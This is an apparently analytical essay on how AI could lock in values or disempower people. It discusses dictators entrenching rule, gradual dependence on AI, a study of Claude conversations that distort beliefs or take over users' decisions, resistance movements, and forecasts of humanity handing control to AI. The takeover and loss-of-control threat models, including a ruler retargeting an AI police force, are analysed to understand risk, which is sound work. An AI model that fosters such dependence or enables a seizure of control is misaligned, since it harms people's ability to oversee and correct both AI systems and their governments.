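Even a risk this high wouldn't rule out lock-in. If the risk halved in each later period, the ruler would still have about a 17% chance of lasting forever. Many people might try, and if ten rulers did so one after another, each with a 17% chance, there would be an 84% chance that at least one succeeded. This assumes that each failure leaves the next ruler free to try, but people who had just escaped a dictatorship might make another attempt much harder.

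Factions could also split a regime. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. They might compete indefinitely, and natural selection would then shape the future instead of anyone's original plan. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on a compromise and build AI to enforce it. They also think that aligned AIs with different goals might be about equally good at winning wars or growing an economy. If so, competition wouldn't favour any particular values. Both replies depend on being able to align AI reliably. A compromise also requires each side to check that the other hasn't secretly changed the AI, which nobody can yet do.

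A dictator might later give up power or think more carefully about how to use it. MacAskill thinks dictators are less likely to reflect like this because they never have to listen to opposing arguments. Technology might also one day let people make their own beliefs permanent, so that a religious zealot could choose never to doubt. Still, a ruler who holds power for a long time but keeps changing the law hasn't locked in any particular values, and some rulers may prefer to stay free to change it.

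The hardest risk to reduce is one that nobody has thought of, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that some sources of drift may be unknown. Suppose that, however well the regime was designed, unknown causes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending it each year. It would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost none of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its total yearly risk would have to be below 1 in a million. Resetting AIs and comparing their votes might help, but no institution could run a test long enough to prove that they did.

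For people alive today, though, a regime that lasted a mere 10,000 years would be hard to distinguish from a permanent one.

### Dependence that nobody plans

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. In the American economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of this work, people might still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have much less power to back up those choices.

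Rulers of oil states depend less on taxing their citizens' work, so they have less reason to listen to their citizens, and they can use oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

This could happen even if nobody wanted it. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and an army that waited for human approval might lose a battle. Fixing one problem could also make another worse. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would depend on the government for money when it no longer needed their work or taxes.

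This would count as lock-in only if people couldn't reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have permanently lost every realistic way to regain their influence. By that test, relying on AI isn't enough. Suppose AI does 80% of a ministry's work, and the ministry can train enough people to take back 10% of the total each year. It could return to human staff in eight years. But if nobody were left to train them, or if the country would lose a war in the meantime, the change might be permanent in practice even though the law still allowed a return.

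Some evidence suggests that people are handing personal decisions to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgements and personal decisions. Some people, for example, asked for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner and seemed to send it unchanged. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

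In conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who send in ratings may simply have changed. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average, which is worrying because companies use people's approval to train AI. The study shows that some people like to defer to AI, but it covers only individuals using one company's product. Someone who lets Claude write their personal messages can still vote against the government, so the study doesn't show that whole societies are losing the ability to stop deferring to AI.

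### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or freedom organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Countries also have different laws and traditions, so AI wouldn't spread through all of them in the same way or at the same speed.

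He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect powerful AI. This change could happen before such AI exists. Fear of losing control could lead people to restrict AI so much that what they fear never happens.

This is a good objection to any forecast in which people don't resist, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. The textile workers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which employers no longer need them. A backlash would therefore have the best chance early, while AI still depended on people to build its data centres, repair its power lines and guard both. Jedlička also allows that a government might crush an uprising and emerge stronger, which could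 delay change for decades or even fix the country's path permanently.

Differences between countries would help prevent lock-in only if cautious countries could stay independent. A country that kept people in most jobs might grow more slowly than its neighbours and eventually have to copy them. But it could preserve skills and institutions that others had lost, and show people elsewhere that another way of living was possible, much as richer countries once did for Soviet party members.

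### How unplanned lock-in compares with a plan

Unplanned lock-in would probably take much longer than a deliberate attempt. A ruler needs to convert only a handful of organisations to AGI, while a society would drift into dependence only as most of its workplaces, its government and its habits changed, which could easily take ten years or more. People would also keep their savings, votes and skills for some time after they lost their jobs. If people ever do lose most of their influence this way, ten to thirty years after AGI seems a reasonable guess for when it would happen.

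Kulveit and colleagues quote a faster and much grimmer forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He thinks this handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die in the following decade. The forecast is one person's judgement, and it gives calendar dates rather than years after AGI. Jedlička thinks the social forces he describes could take years or decades to act, so a gradual loss of human control could look unstoppable until a sudden revolt interrupted it.

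Losing control slowly doesn't necessarily give people more time to respond. Seizing a data centre or ordering a million robots would alarm people, but there would be no such obvious moment if thousands of offices each gave AI slightly more work. Each decision might be sensible, and many would be popular. By the time most people agreed they had lost something important, taking that work back from AI might mean giving up much of their income. Some of this dependence on AI could build up before AGI arrives.

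Gradual dependence on AI could also make a deliberate takeover much faster. A society could spend 20 years becoming dependent without anyone intending to lock in anything, and then lose control of the AI in a week. A ruler who wants to automate a human police force has to build the machines, connect the records and get past the officers who object. If the police already consist mostly of AI, the ruler only has to change whose orders it follows.
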